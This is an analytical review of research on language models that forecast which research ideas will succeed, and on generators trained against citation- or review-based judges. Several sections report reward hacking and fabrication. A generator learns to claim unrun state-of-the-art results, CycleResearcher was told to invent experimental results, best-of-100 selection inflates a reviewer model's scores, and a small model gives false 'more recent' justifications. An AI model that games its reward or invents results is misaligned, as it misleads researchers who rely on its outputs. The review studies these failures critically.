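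Wen and colleagues split the data at 1 June 2024, which they give as the knowledge cutoff of their base model, GPT-4.1, to avoid testing the model on answers it had already seen. Every test pair includes at least one idea published after that date, and the training pairs are older.

### Retrieval and fine-tuning

The system first looks for related work. GPT-4.1 writes a search query, such as a question about one component of a new method, and a search engine returns 15 papers from before the cutoff. A language model discards irrelevant papers and summarises the rest as they relate to the query. The search continues until the system judges it has enough. On 600 test pairs, summaries of full papers raised untrained GPT-4.1's score from 42.0 percent without retrieval to 53.0 percent, while abstracts lowered it to 38.8 percent.

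Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to output the label directly from the goal, the two ideas and the retrieved summaries. Accuracy on the 1,585 test pairs rose from 51.4 to 77.0 percent. Training the model to write out its reasoning first didn't help; accuracy was about 48 percent. The reasoning used for training came from GPT-4.1, and the researchers filtered it only by whether the answer was right. As in mathematics, this can let flawed reasoning through. Fine-tuning the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on the labels raised its accuracy only from 45.0 to 53.7 percent, which suggests that the data has no very simple shortcut for predicting the label.

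### What the accuracy figures mean

Language models often favour whichever option comes first. Wen and colleagues therefore presented each pair in both orders and counted it as correct only if the model named the winner both times. Under this rule, a model that cannot tell which option is the winner can get different scores depending on how it guesses.

| Forecaster | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Always picks the first idea | 0% |
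| Tosses a coin for each order separately | 25% |
| Tosses one coin per pair and keeps the answer | 50% |
| Knows half the answers, otherwise picks the first idea | 50% |

Untrained GPT-4.1 could have scored 51.4 percent by always answering consistently but being right only half the time, or by answering consistently on 69 percent of pairs and being right on three quarters of those. The scores don't separate inconsistency from lack of knowledge, which weakens Wen and colleagues' conclusion that untrained models do no better than random guessing. Some of the improvement from fine-tuning may also come from learning to disregard the order in which the ideas are presented.

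The comparison with people used 45 pairs of ideas on five topics in language processing. Five researchers judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each, and 68 percent of the 25 researchers had published on their assigned topic. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent), while the system was right on 29 (64.4 percent). With so few pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the system's accuracy is roughly 50 to 78 percent. If the system and the experts were equally accurate and made unrelated errors, a gap of seven or more pairs would appear about one time in seven.

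When the researchers counted only the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, the experts' score was 60.0 percent, or 27 pairs, two fewer than the system. The system also faced a stricter test, because it had to be right in both orders while the experts answered each pair only once. The system plausibly beats experts, but these data don't establish it. The experts' majority did no better than a coin toss, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on human intuition.

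### Shortcuts and published results

A model can pick winning ideas without understanding them if some superficial feature correlates with winning. Wen and colleagues tested whether the system relied on three such features. Its accuracy hardly depended on whether the winning idea was the newer or the older one, but it slightly favoured longer descriptions. Adding the names of famous laboratories, such as OpenAI, to descriptions of the losing ideas had little effect.

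The researchers also had a language model propose other features by comparing ideas the system preferred with ideas it rejected. For each of 289 features, they split the test pairs by whether the winner or the loser had more of it. Average accuracy was 81.3 percent when the feature favoured the winner and 68.5 percent when it didn't. This 13-point gap is larger than one would expect from a system the researchers describe as robust. But it doesn't prove that the system relies on a shortcut, because a sound forecaster would also use features that tend to accompany success, and would do worse where those features mislead.

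A harder problem is that every pair comes from a paper whose authors usually wanted one method to win. They choose the benchmarks, tend to put more effort into tuning their own method, and rarely publish if it loses. A forecaster could therefore score well by recognising which method a paper was written to promote. The recency test is evidence against the simplest version of this, always picking the newer idea. But the labels may still be biased. If a paper's authors tuned their baseline badly, the forecaster learns to predict a win that a fair test might not reproduce.

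To test the system on unpublished work, Wen and colleagues used 35 ideas from an earlier study in which language models and experts proposed new ways of prompting models, and other researchers carried them out. None of these projects had appeared online. Comparing each idea with its baseline and dropping ties left 33 pairs, and the system predicted the winner in 21 of them (63.6 percent). The 95 percent interval runs from about 47 to 80 percent, so it includes both the 50 percent expected from guessing and the 77 percent the system scored on published pairs. The system should also be compared with the better of two simple rules, always picking the baseline or always picking the new idea, which scores above 50 percent unless the two sides won equally often.

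Wen and colleagues suggest training an idea generator against the forecaster but don't test this. The generator could exploit any shortcut the forecaster uses, as Yu and Xiong's rephrasers did with an academic tone. Wen and colleagues' labels at least record whether an idea worked, unlike the citation counts used to train some other judges of ideas.

### Smaller forecasters and newer test sets

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and labelled each pair with the winner on one benchmark. Leaderboards include methods from many papers, so the two ideas often come from different authors, and the label depends less on which method a single paper favours. However, differences in training conditions can also decide the winner, a problem Wen and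 colleagues avoided by taking both ideas from the same paper.

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on these pairs reached 77.1 percent accuracy, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. Mule and colleagues used the same two-order rule and report that random guessing scores 25 percent under it. Their trained models answered consistently on more than 85 percent of pairs.

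The result depends heavily on the test set. In the main test, the ideas came from the same years and field as the training ideas. On a second test of 705 pairs from other fields, with results published in 2024 or later, the same model scored 45.7 percent, the best of the paper's trained models 49.1 percent and GPT-5 46.0 percent. The second test is harder because of the later dates and different fields, and because it includes pairs with very close scores, which the main test left out.

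Mule and colleagues report that their best small model scored 67.5 percent on a version of the test set built by Wen and colleagues, compared with 51.4 percent for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 system reached 77.0 percent on nearly the same data, so the small model achieved much of the improvement at far lower cost. The small model also learned to write a justification before answering, but its justifications got shorter as training continued. In some, it wrote only that one idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

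### Forecasts of experiments not yet run

Tests on published results can't fully separate a model's forecasting ability from its memory of those results or from authors' choices. Several studies in late 2026 therefore had models predict the results of new experiments, then compared the predictions with what happened.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) uses 288 ideas for eight past competitions on Kaggle, a data-science contest site. Three language models proposed changes to working programs and implemented them. Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the current program and its score, the idea and the change in code. To compare results across tasks, the researchers divided each change in score by the standard deviation of all changes on that task.

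| Model | Variance explained (R²) | Direction right | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The last column, calculated from the published figures by dividing the R² by the slope in the column before it, shows the average actual gain for each standard deviation of predicted gain. This is more useful than the slope to a developer choosing experiments, who knows the prediction and wants the outcome. When Claude Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 1 standard deviation, the average gain was about 0.8, so for this purpose the predictions were slightly too large. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate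 large changes, because an idea that improved the score by 2 standard deviations had a predicted gain of only about 1.2 from the best model. But any imperfect forecaster shows this pattern, since the largest outcomes include luck that nobody could predict.

In a simple model with normally distributed outcomes, the idea a forecaster ranks highest gives on average √R² of the gain from the best idea, with both gains measured from the average idea. That is 70 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 36 percent for Kimi K3. These figures are probably too high for everyday use. The researchers asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, so that outcomes would be spread evenly. When every idea is meant to help, the outcomes span a narrower range and the ideas are harder to rank. The tasks are also well-known public competitions, and accuracy varied widely between them. The best model's R² was 0.94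 on one and 0.39 on another.

The study found no sign that models were too optimistic about their own ideas. A model's predictions for its own ideas were only 0.01 standard deviations higher than other models' predictions (interval −0.06 to 0.08). This matters because research agents often judge their own proposals.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments that research agents and human experts had run on four tasks. The models saw each experiment's description and the earlier results from the same run. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each prediction's error by the average change between successive scores. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an error of 0.608, and guessing the best score so far gave 0.561. They also repeated 24 experiments nine times each and found that random variation alone causes an error of at least 0.211, so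 no forecaster could do better than that. The best models' error was about halfway between 0.608 and 0.211.

### Agents forecasting their own experiments

An agent that has read a paper, studied its code and searched the literature should forecast its own experiments better than an outsider. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested this with six frontier models and seven recent papers on language processing. Each model proposed five small experiments per paper, once alone and once as a team of several copies. For each proposal, the model specified a measurable result that would count as success and estimated its probability. It then ranked the five proposals. Separate agents attempted all 415 experiments.

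For comparison, a fresh copy of the same model made the same forecasts from only the paper and the written proposals. Kanke scored both sets of forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and a forecast of 0.7 for a success scores 0.09. The proposing agents averaged 0.192, clearly better than the 0.240 from a forecast based on how often experiments on the other papers succeeded. But they beat their fresh copies by only 0.006, with a 95 percent interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse, so the agents' own reading and search did not measurably improve their forecasts. Averaging the forecasts of fresh copies of all six models gave a slightly better score, 0.179.

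An agent's top-ranked experiment matched the one that three model auditors later rated most valuable in 38 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. Choosing the experiment the agent had written down first did about as well. The gap between the two methods was 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15.

The result on forecasts may be partly due to the study's design, because each proposal had to be detailed enough for another agent to carry out. The fresh copy may therefore have read most of what the proposer had learned. Seven papers are also too few to detect a small benefit, and models rather than people judged how valuable the experiments were. Even so, an agent's confidence in its own plan deserves no extra weight just because it did the background work.

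### Records of past experiments

Previous results from similar experiments help much more. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) define a "research world model" as one that predicts the effect of a proposed change in a given research setting. They assembled 2,653 experiments, totaling about 172,000 GPU-hours, in nine settings that ranged from pretraining small language models to speeding up a trained one. Claude Opus 5, whose weights were not updated, then predicted the gain from new changes with or without records of earlier experiments in its prompt.

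Wang and colleagues used Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well the predicted order matched the real one. Across five settings, records from the same setting raised the average correlation from 0.506 to 0.774. A method that predicts from the nearest past cases averaged about 0.56, so copying the results of similar experiments can't alone explain the gain. In five pretraining settings, records from the other four raised the average from 0.628 to 0.729.

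Better predictions also led to better choices. When 3 of 16 candidates were selected, using records from the same setting reduced the gain lost from missing the best candidate by an average of 58 percent. Using these records also raised the best gain found by 15.8 percent in a simulation of repeated research in one pretraining setting, with 24 selections over eight rounds.

In that pretraining setting, records mattered more than the choice of model. The worst of 13 models with records had a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.62 for the best model without them. But predictions based on records can be wrong when the starting points differ. The nearest-case method predicted that a variant of the Muon optimiser would improve results in a setting called Nanochat, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. Nanochat already used Muon, however, and the change made results worse. Claude Opus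 5 predicted the loss almost exactly without any records. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping full records, including those of experiments that brought no improvement.

### Errors about ideas that nobody runs

Kanke and Wang and colleagues could measure forecasting errors because they had results for both low-ranked and high-ranked ideas. A developer who uses forecasts to save compute doesn't run the low-ranked ideas, and so never learns which would have worked.

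Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 ideas, of which 200 would work. The forecaster approves 200, and 120 of those succeed. The developer sees a 60 percent success rate but not the 80 good ideas among the 800 rejected. If the pool had contained only 120 good ideas and the forecaster had found them all, the developer's records would look the same.

A forecaster's overestimates are easier to correct than its underestimates. If it scores a bad idea highly, the developer wastes one run but can add the result to the forecaster's training data. Good ideas with low scores don't get run, so they produce no results to learn from. If the forecaster underrates unusual optimisers, for example, the developer runs none of them, and retraining on completed experiments leaves the bias in place. Adding past records doesn't help either if they contain no such experiments. Published papers have a similar gap, since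 researchers try only the ideas they believe in and mostly report those that work.

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) measured how much these missed ideas lower a research agent's performance. Their agent worked on 20 machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours on one GPU for each. At every step it proposed 15 candidate programs, and a language model compared them in pairs, in a knockout tournament, to choose which one to run. On a scale where 1 is the best published result, this raised the average score from 0.684 with random choice to 0.711. Letting the model run five-minute pilot experiments before choosing raised it to 0.729. Both improvements were modest, and their intervals only just excluded chance.

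The researchers also built an ideal selector that ran all 15 candidates and kept the one with the best validation score, counting only the chosen candidate's run against the time limit. It reached 0.748. The judge therefore achieved about 40 percent of the possible improvement without pilot experiments and about 70 percent with them. Calculating these percentages requires running the rejected candidates too, and 15 runs per step would be impractical for a developer to do routinely.

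Testing a forecaster on old records has the same problem. For quick tests, Foster and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of candidates from earlier runs of the agent, and treated as better the candidate that eventually led to the higher score. But the earlier agent had mostly developed candidates with good early scores. A candidate might count as worse only because the agent neglected it, so a forecaster can score well by favoring the same candidates the agent did. Foster and colleagues acknowledge this bias and base their main claims on the full runs. Stopping experiments partway also hides errors, since the final result of a stopped run is never seen. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) separately tests language models on deciding whether to stop a run.

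A check that takes less compute is to run a small random sample of the rejected ideas. In the example with 1,000 ideas, running 40 of the 800 rejected ones would increase the number of runs by a fifth and find about four that work. Since the sample contains one in 20 of the rejected ideas, four successes would imply about 80 among all 800. That estimate is rough, with a 95 percent interval from about 30 to 185, but it would show that the forecaster was missing good ideas. The sample would also provide examples of wrongly rejected ideas for the forecaster's next version.

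## Training idea generators with a learned judge

A model that ranks ideas can also provide the reward for training another model to propose them. Wen and colleagues did not test their forecaster this way, but other teams have tried it with judges trained on citations or reviewers' scores. These are available for far more papers than clean benchmark comparisons are.

### Learning to predict citations

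*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two models. Scientific Judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers and predicts which has more citations. Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of one paper and proposes a follow-up idea, and Scientific Judge provides the reward used to train it.

The judge's training data comes from 2.1 million preprints published through 2024. The team paired papers from the same subfield with similar dates, keeping only pairs whose citation counts differed by at least 8 and whose lower count was at least 30 percent below the higher. This left 720,341 pairs, 83 percent of them in physics. The generative judge writes out its reasoning before choosing a paper. The team trained it using GRPO with a verifiable reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one.

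The table gives accuracy before and after training for judges built on Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters.

| Test | Pairs | 4B before | 4B after | 30B before | 30B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 58.1% | 77.3% | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 64.7% | 80.9% | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 65.3% | 79.4% | 76.8% | 88.5% |
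| Online attention | 599 | 70.5% | 82.6% | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 53.1% | 56.3% | 65.0% | 70.6% |

Like Wen and colleagues, Tong and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the model picks the right paper in both orders, so some of the improvement comes from the model choosing the same paper more consistently when the order changes. An untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 5.3 percent, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing at random in each order, and training raised this to 61.9 percent. GPT-5.4 Thinking, with no special training, scored 81.6 percent on the main test. It got 11 fewer pairs right than the trained 30-billion-parameter judge, too small a gap to establish which is better. GPT-5.4 did better on computer science, and the trained judge did better on mathematics and physics.

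The test on 2025 papers rules out memory as the main explanation, because accuracy still rose by almost 12 points on the 194 pairs from September to December, which postdate both Qwen3 models. But the citation counts date from July 2026, about 7 to 19 months after publication. The paper defines impact as expected citations over all future years, so this test covers only the start of that period.

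The judge's training carried over only partly to other fields. When the team trained the smaller judge only on computer science papers, its accuracy on physics rose from 51.8 to 60.6 percent, while training on all fields raised it to 74.1 percent. Most of the improvement in physics therefore depended on physics papers. In biology, which was absent from the main training data, the smaller judge judged only five more pairs correctly after training than before.

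### Rewarding ideas by tournament

Scientific Thinker trains on 4,000 highly cited papers from January to July 2025. For each paper, it proposes eight ideas, each written as a title and an abstract. The 4-billion-parameter judge compares all 28 pairs of ideas, and each idea's reward is the fraction of its seven comparisons that it wins.

All the ideas in a group respond to the same paper, so differences in scale between prompts can't affect the reward. But the rewards in a group always average 0.5, however good the ideas are, so the reward curve can't show whether the generator is improving.

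The rewards also don't reflect how much better one idea is than another. If the judge ranks four ideas consistently, they get rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, whether the best one is far ahead or barely better than the rest. Comparisons between nearly equal ideas, where the judge is probably least reliable, therefore influence training as much as clear ones.

The accuracy figures are little evidence of how well the judge handles close comparisons. Pairs in the main test differ by at least 32 citations, and the higher count is at least double the lower. The pairs with review scores come from the top and bottom tenths of each year's papers. Eight ideas that one model writes about the same paper probably differ much less. The test closest to this case uses 245 pairs of papers on similar topics. Training improved accuracy on those pairs by 8 to 12 points, but they also differ by at least 32 citations.

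### Three language models decide the wins

Tong and colleagues compared the generator with its untrained version by having both propose an idea for each of 200 papers. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on which idea was better. The 30-billion-parameter Thinker won 81.5 percent of the votes, and the 4-billion-parameter Thinker won 76.5 percent. On 200 papers from August to December 2025, all later than the generator's training data, they won 83.0 and 76.0 percent respectively.

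All three evaluators used the same prompt as the reward model, which was to pick the paper with more citations from a pair, assuming both came out at the same time. The evaluation therefore measures whether an idea that one language model rates as citable gets the same rating from three others. Their majority vote picked the more cited paper in 84.4 percent of real pairs from the main test, which is some reason to trust it. But nobody carried out the ideas or observed their later impact, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation may not fully reflect that impact.

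In another experiment, they trained a second 30-billion-parameter generator, using a Qwen3 model that had not been trained on citation data as the judge. This generator won 73.0 percent of comparisons on the earlier papers and 70.5 percent on the later ones. Its lead over an even split was about 60 to 75 percent as large as that of the generator trained with the citation-trained judge. Citation training adds something, but most of the lead seems to come from preferences that language models already share.

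The trained generator's ideas were also compared with ideas from the three evaluators. The generator won 61.0 percent of comparisons with GPT-5.2 and 58.5 percent with GLM-5, but only 43.0 percent with Gemini 3 Pro. Here too, it had an advantage because it had been trained on the question that decided the comparisons.

The judge is also trained on abstracts of finished work, whose citation counts partly reflect how good the work was, but it scores generated abstracts of work that doesn't exist. In real papers, a confident tone or a promising claim may accompany good work, but a generator can produce either without doing any work.

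### Comparing generated ideas with historical ones

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, try to make the training and the evaluation less circular. They sampled 100,000 computer science papers published from 2010 to 2024. A language model extracted a research goal and a description of the idea from each paper, leaving out the results. They divided each paper's citations by its age and sorted the papers into five classes, from at most 0.32 citations a year to 40 or more.

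The researchers used half of the papers to train the reward model and the other half to train the generator, so that the generator couldn't earn rewards by reproducing ideas the reward model had memorised. The reward model, based on Qwen3-8B, predicted the right class for 48.0 percent of test papers and came within one class for 90.6 percent. GPT-5, without training for this task, predicted the right class for 27.7 percent.

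Kale and colleagues criticise the training pairs in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* because the two papers in a pair usually have different goals. A judge can then learn which topics are popular instead of which idea best serves a given goal. Their own method has a similar weakness. Each paper supplies one goal and one idea, so the reward model is never trained on two ideas for the same goal. It could predict many of the classes from the goal alone, but this wouldn't help it in reinforcement learning, where it has to rank four ideas for one goal. The published accuracy doesn't measure how well it ranks ideas for the same goal.

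For the evaluation, three OpenAI models judged whether each generated idea was impactful relative to the original paper's idea, given the research goal. The table gives the share of 7,472 generated ideas that passed.

| Evaluator | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
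| Majority vote | 30.7% | 26.6% | 51.7% |

Every evaluator preferred the generator trained with reinforcement learning, so this ranking is fairly robust. The pass rates mean little, since they range from 20 to 82 percent for the same ideas.

A historical idea gives the evaluators a fixed point of comparison with a known citation record. The decision still depends on a language model's opinion, which there is reason to doubt. When Kale and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict which of five citation classes was correct, it was right 23.9 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for random guessing. Its predictions did correlate moderately with the true classes, at 0.35.

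One of the paper's examples suggests that the evaluators might instead be rewarding invented results. The goal is to detect fake faces using colour, infrared and depth images. The base model's idea is a general design. After reinforcement learning, the generator's idea includes names for the system and each module, and a claim that the system achieves state-of-the-art performance on two benchmarks with far fewer labelled samples. Nobody had built the system or run those tests. However, the idea is also more specific than the base model's, which is an advantage, and a single example can't show how often the generator invents results.

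### CycleResearcher and its independent reviewer

In an earlier project, *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write whole machine-learning papers. They told it to make up the experimental results because running real experiments would have slowed training. Its reward came from CycleReviewer, a 123-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on conference reviews.

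CycleReviewer simulates several reviewers and averages their scores on a scale from 1 to 10. An individual human reviewer's score differed from the average of the paper's other reviewers by a mean of 1.16 points, while CycleReviewer's differed from that same average by 0.92. CycleReviewer's smaller error comes partly from averaging, which removes much of the noise in a single person's score. Its accept-or-reject decisions matched the actual outcome 74.2 percent of the time, slightly less often than individual reviewers' did (75.4 percent).

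Weng and colleagues had the generator write three papers for each of several thousand reference lists. They then trained it to prefer the paper with the highest CycleReviewer score over the one with the lowest, and repeated the process. Reinforcement learning raised the 12-billion-parameter generator's average score from 5.12 to 5.36, above the 5.24 CycleReviewer gave human preprints.

Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the generator could learn to exploit CycleReviewer's faults. As a check, they had an independently trained reviewer rescore the papers. The average score fell from 5.36 to 5.29, and the predicted acceptance rate fell from 31.07 to 28.65 percent. (The paper also gives 35.13 percent as CycleReviewer's acceptance rate for the same generator.)

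The new reviewer's scores were 0.07 points lower. The drop should have been much larger if the generator had mainly exploited quirks of one trained network, so this is some evidence against that kind of reward hacking. The evidence is limited because 0.07 is nearly a third of the 0.24 points that reinforcement learning had added. To measure how much of the improvement survives, researchers would also need the new reviewer's score for the generator before reinforcement learning.

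The check can't rule out faults that both reviewers share. Two reviewers trained on human reviews may both reward polished writing and impressive results. Neither can detect from the text that the experiments were never run, so a generator could raise both scores by inventing better numbers.

The check also covers papers that had gone through little optimisation. Writing 100 papers and keeping the best raised the average score CycleReviewer gave from 5.36 to 7.02, a far larger increase than reinforcement learning produced. Weng and colleagues gave papers selected this way to three experienced reviewers of language-processing research. Each scored 10 papers by CycleResearcher and 10 by AI Scientist, an earlier system that prompts commercial models to do research.

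| Papers | CycleReviewer's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | 6.4 |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |

CycleReviewer scored the selected papers well above accepted ones, while human reviewers scored them well below. The human scores for accepted papers come from the original conference reviewers, so some of the difference could arise because the expert panel that scored the selected papers was stricter. But the panel's average score was only 0.7 points below CycleReviewer's for AI Scientist's papers, compared with 2.2 points below for CycleResearcher's. The extra 1.5 points probably come mostly from selecting papers by CycleReviewer's score. The panel still preferred CycleResearcher's papers to AI Scientist's, so the reward had some value. Without human scores for unselected papers, it is unclear whether choosing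 the best of 100 improved quality at all.

### Fashion, presentation and scale

The main objection to these rewards is that citations and reviews measure reception as well as quality. Kale and colleagues list popularity, institutional advantage and dominant research paradigms among the influences on citations. Tong and colleagues add that some important papers attract few citations at first, so a judge trained on current counts learns to undervalue such papers.

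A judge biased towards fashionable topics ranks existing papers wrongly, and a generator trained on that judge can make the problem worse by filling the pool with fashionable ideas. Citation rewards also don't account for duplication. If the judge scores a popular topic highly, it will score the hundredth proposal on that topic as highly as the first, even though the field gains little from the last 99.

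Supporters of citations argue that no other signal exists on the same scale. The 720,341 pairs used for Scientific Judge are 120 times as many as Wen and colleagues had for predicting benchmark results. Expert labels would be slower to collect and have their own biases. *ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also argues that citations are the most widely accepted quantitative measure of impact in AI research.

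Some evidence suggests that Scientific Judge learned to recognize more than prestige. Training still improved accuracy by at least 8 points on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and published in the same quarter. The judge's success on conference review scores also suggests that citations and reviews partly reflect the same qualities. But the judge reads only titles and abstracts, so these tests don't separate the quality of the work from the quality of its presentation.

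More data doesn't correct a consistent preference for fashionable topics, because the judge learns that preference more accurately. The defence is therefore stronger for using citations to find papers that deserve a second look than for using them as a generator's only reward.

### Rejected papers that became influential

ReviewGuard is a system for finding such papers. Rasool and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to write conference reviews, then used GRPO to bring its ratings closer to later citation counts. For a paper with c citations, a rating r earns

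10 − 1.8 · |r − min(10, c/5)|,

plus a bonus of 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the rating is at least 7. A paper with 30 citations has a target of 6, so a rating of 5 earns 8.2.

The test of ReviewGuard used papers that one conference had rejected and another venue later published. Among the 1,000 most cited of these, ReviewGuard's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with later citations, compared with 0.492 for the original reviewers' ratings. ReviewGuard rated 10.2 percent of the high-impact papers at 7 or higher, compared with 1.8 percent for the reviewers. For example, MMBench, a test for models that process images and text, received an average rating of 5.25 from its reviewers and 7.70 from ReviewGuard, and it later collected 1,618 citations.

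The result supports the view that citations contain information missing from review scores, but the comparison is unfair to the reviewers. Conferences reject papers largely because of low ratings, so a set of rejected papers excludes most papers rated 7 or higher. The test therefore leaves out most of the good papers that reviewers rated highly, and the narrow range of the remaining ratings also tends to lower the correlation. The papers may also have improved between rejection and publication, in which case the reviewers could have been right about the version they read.

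ReviewGuard also rates these papers higher on average than the reviewers did, at 6.08 compared with 5.11. Adding a point to every reviewer's score would also have passed more high-impact papers. Judging ReviewGuard's benefit to editors would require knowing how many unimportant papers it rates at 7 or higher.

Other figures are hard to reconcile. Rasool and colleagues define high-impact papers as the top 12 percent of 2,365, with at least 120 citations each. That would be about 284 papers, yet those ranked 101 to 200 average only 47 citations. They say that no test paper appeared in the fine-tuning data, but give 20,861 as the size of both the whole dataset and the fine-tuning set. The correlation was only 0.461 on the validation set. Citation training plausibly helps, since the model's correlation before that stage was 0.681, but the exact size of the advantage is doubtful.

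DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, reached a correlation of 0.748 without being trained on citations. It may have judged the papers well or recognised famous ones. ReviewGuard may also have recognised famous papers, because its base model came out in 2024, after some of the best-known papers in the test had attracted attention.

### Testing the ideas on people and in experiments

Few studies test the generated ideas with anything other than language models. Neither Tong and colleagues nor Kale and colleagues report a human evaluation of their generators' ideas, and neither group carried any of the ideas out. Weng and colleagues include one paper with real experiments, which AI Scientist ran using an idea and design from CycleResearcher. This shows that at least one such idea could be carried out, but one example can't show whether the reward improved the ideas.

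If experts in a blind test preferred Scientific Thinker's ideas to the untrained model's as often as the three language models did, only about 20 comparisons would probably be enough to rule out chance. But expert preference is also a proxy, and the experts in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than chance at predicting which ideas would work. Kale and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si and colleagues as evidence of a gap between the perceived quality of generated ideas and their practical value.

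Carrying out the ideas would be a stronger test. At 103 hours per idea, as in the study Wen and colleagues drew on, implementing both ideas in each of 20 pairs would take about 4,100 hours, or two years of full-time work. Research agents can now run small machine-learning experiments at much lower cost, as they did in Kanke's study. Researchers could run a similar trial by giving agents a shuffled mix of ideas from the trained and untrained generators, with the same computing budget for each, and comparing how many succeed. This would measure whether the ideas work, but not whether other researchers will build on them. Training a generator on citations might make its ideas more likely to be built on without making them more likely to work.

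## Deciding what a research agent should try next

A research agent runs many experiments in sequence, and the best next step depends on what the earlier ones found. A failed experiment can be worth running if it rules out a wrong explanation, so an experiment's immediate result is a poor measure of its value. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni and colleagues, 2026) presents MIRA, a system that trains a critic to forecast how much further a project will improve and uses the forecasts to train the model that chooses the experiments.

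### How MIRA divides the work

MIRA keeps a project's code, results and notes in a Git repository, which serves as the research record. Each round has three steps.

1. A curator, itself a language model, selects relevant evidence from the record and adds the task, the latest score and the remaining budget.
2. The outer loop reads this material and either stops or writes a work order, which states an objective, an approach and criteria for success.
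3. A fresh executor, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, carries out the order, saves its work and leaves a note for the next round.

Only the record carries over from one round to the next. This keeps the prompts short and separates choosing an experiment from the much longer job of running it. Training changes only the outer loop, whose reasoning and instructions made up about a quarter of the tokens that it and the executor generated.

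The division of labour can help even without training. On 30 difficult proof problems, GPT-5.5 alone scored 67.1 percent, while MIRA with GPT-5.5 in every role solved all 30 in each of three trials. Most of the improvement came from working longer, because most of the gap closed when the researchers made the simpler systems continue until they had written as many tokens as MIRA. The remaining gap was concentrated in four problems.

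### Forecasting the improvement still to come

Each research environment has a cheap proxy measure of progress, which a fixed formula converts into a quality between 0 and 1. The reward for a round is the improvement in the best quality so far:

reward = best quality after the round − best quality before it.

Suppose a project starts at 0.2 and its next three results are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7. The rewards are 0.3, 0 and 0.2. Their sum, 0.5, equals the final best minus the starting best (0.7 − 0.2), because each intermediate best is added once and subtracted once. After the first round, the remaining improvement is 0.2, which is the kind of number the critic learns to forecast.

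Because the best result so far can't get worse, a failed experiment only uses up a round of the budget. Continuing never lowers the total reward, so the agent gains no reward by stopping early to save compute.

To get a forecast, the researchers show the critic the curated evidence and ask how much more the project will improve. The possible answers are the letters A to K, which stand for 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.0. The researchers read the probability the critic gives to each letter as the next token, rescale the eleven probabilities to add up to 1, and use them to take a weighted average of the eleven values. If B, C and D (0.1, 0.2 and 0.3) have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 and the other letters have almost none, rescaling gives 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125, and the forecast is about 0.19. In training, a true value between two letters is split between them, so 0.23 becomes a target of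 70 percent on C and 30 percent on D.

The critic forecasts the value of the project in its current state, before the outer loop writes a work order. Its forecast therefore can't be used to choose between two possible orders, unlike the output of models that rank ideas before anyone runs them. The forecast also depends on the agent and its budget. A low value may mean that little improvement is possible, or only that this agent is unlikely to find it, so a developer who cancelled projects with low forecasts could abandon good ones.

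The forecast affects the choice of experiments through training. With the settings that Samanta and colleagues use, the credit for a work order is very nearly

improvement that actually followed − improvement forecast.

If the critic forecast an improvement of 0.19 and the project went on to improve by 0.30, training makes that order more likely, even if the experiment it called for failed. The credit is noisy because it also includes the effects of every later order.

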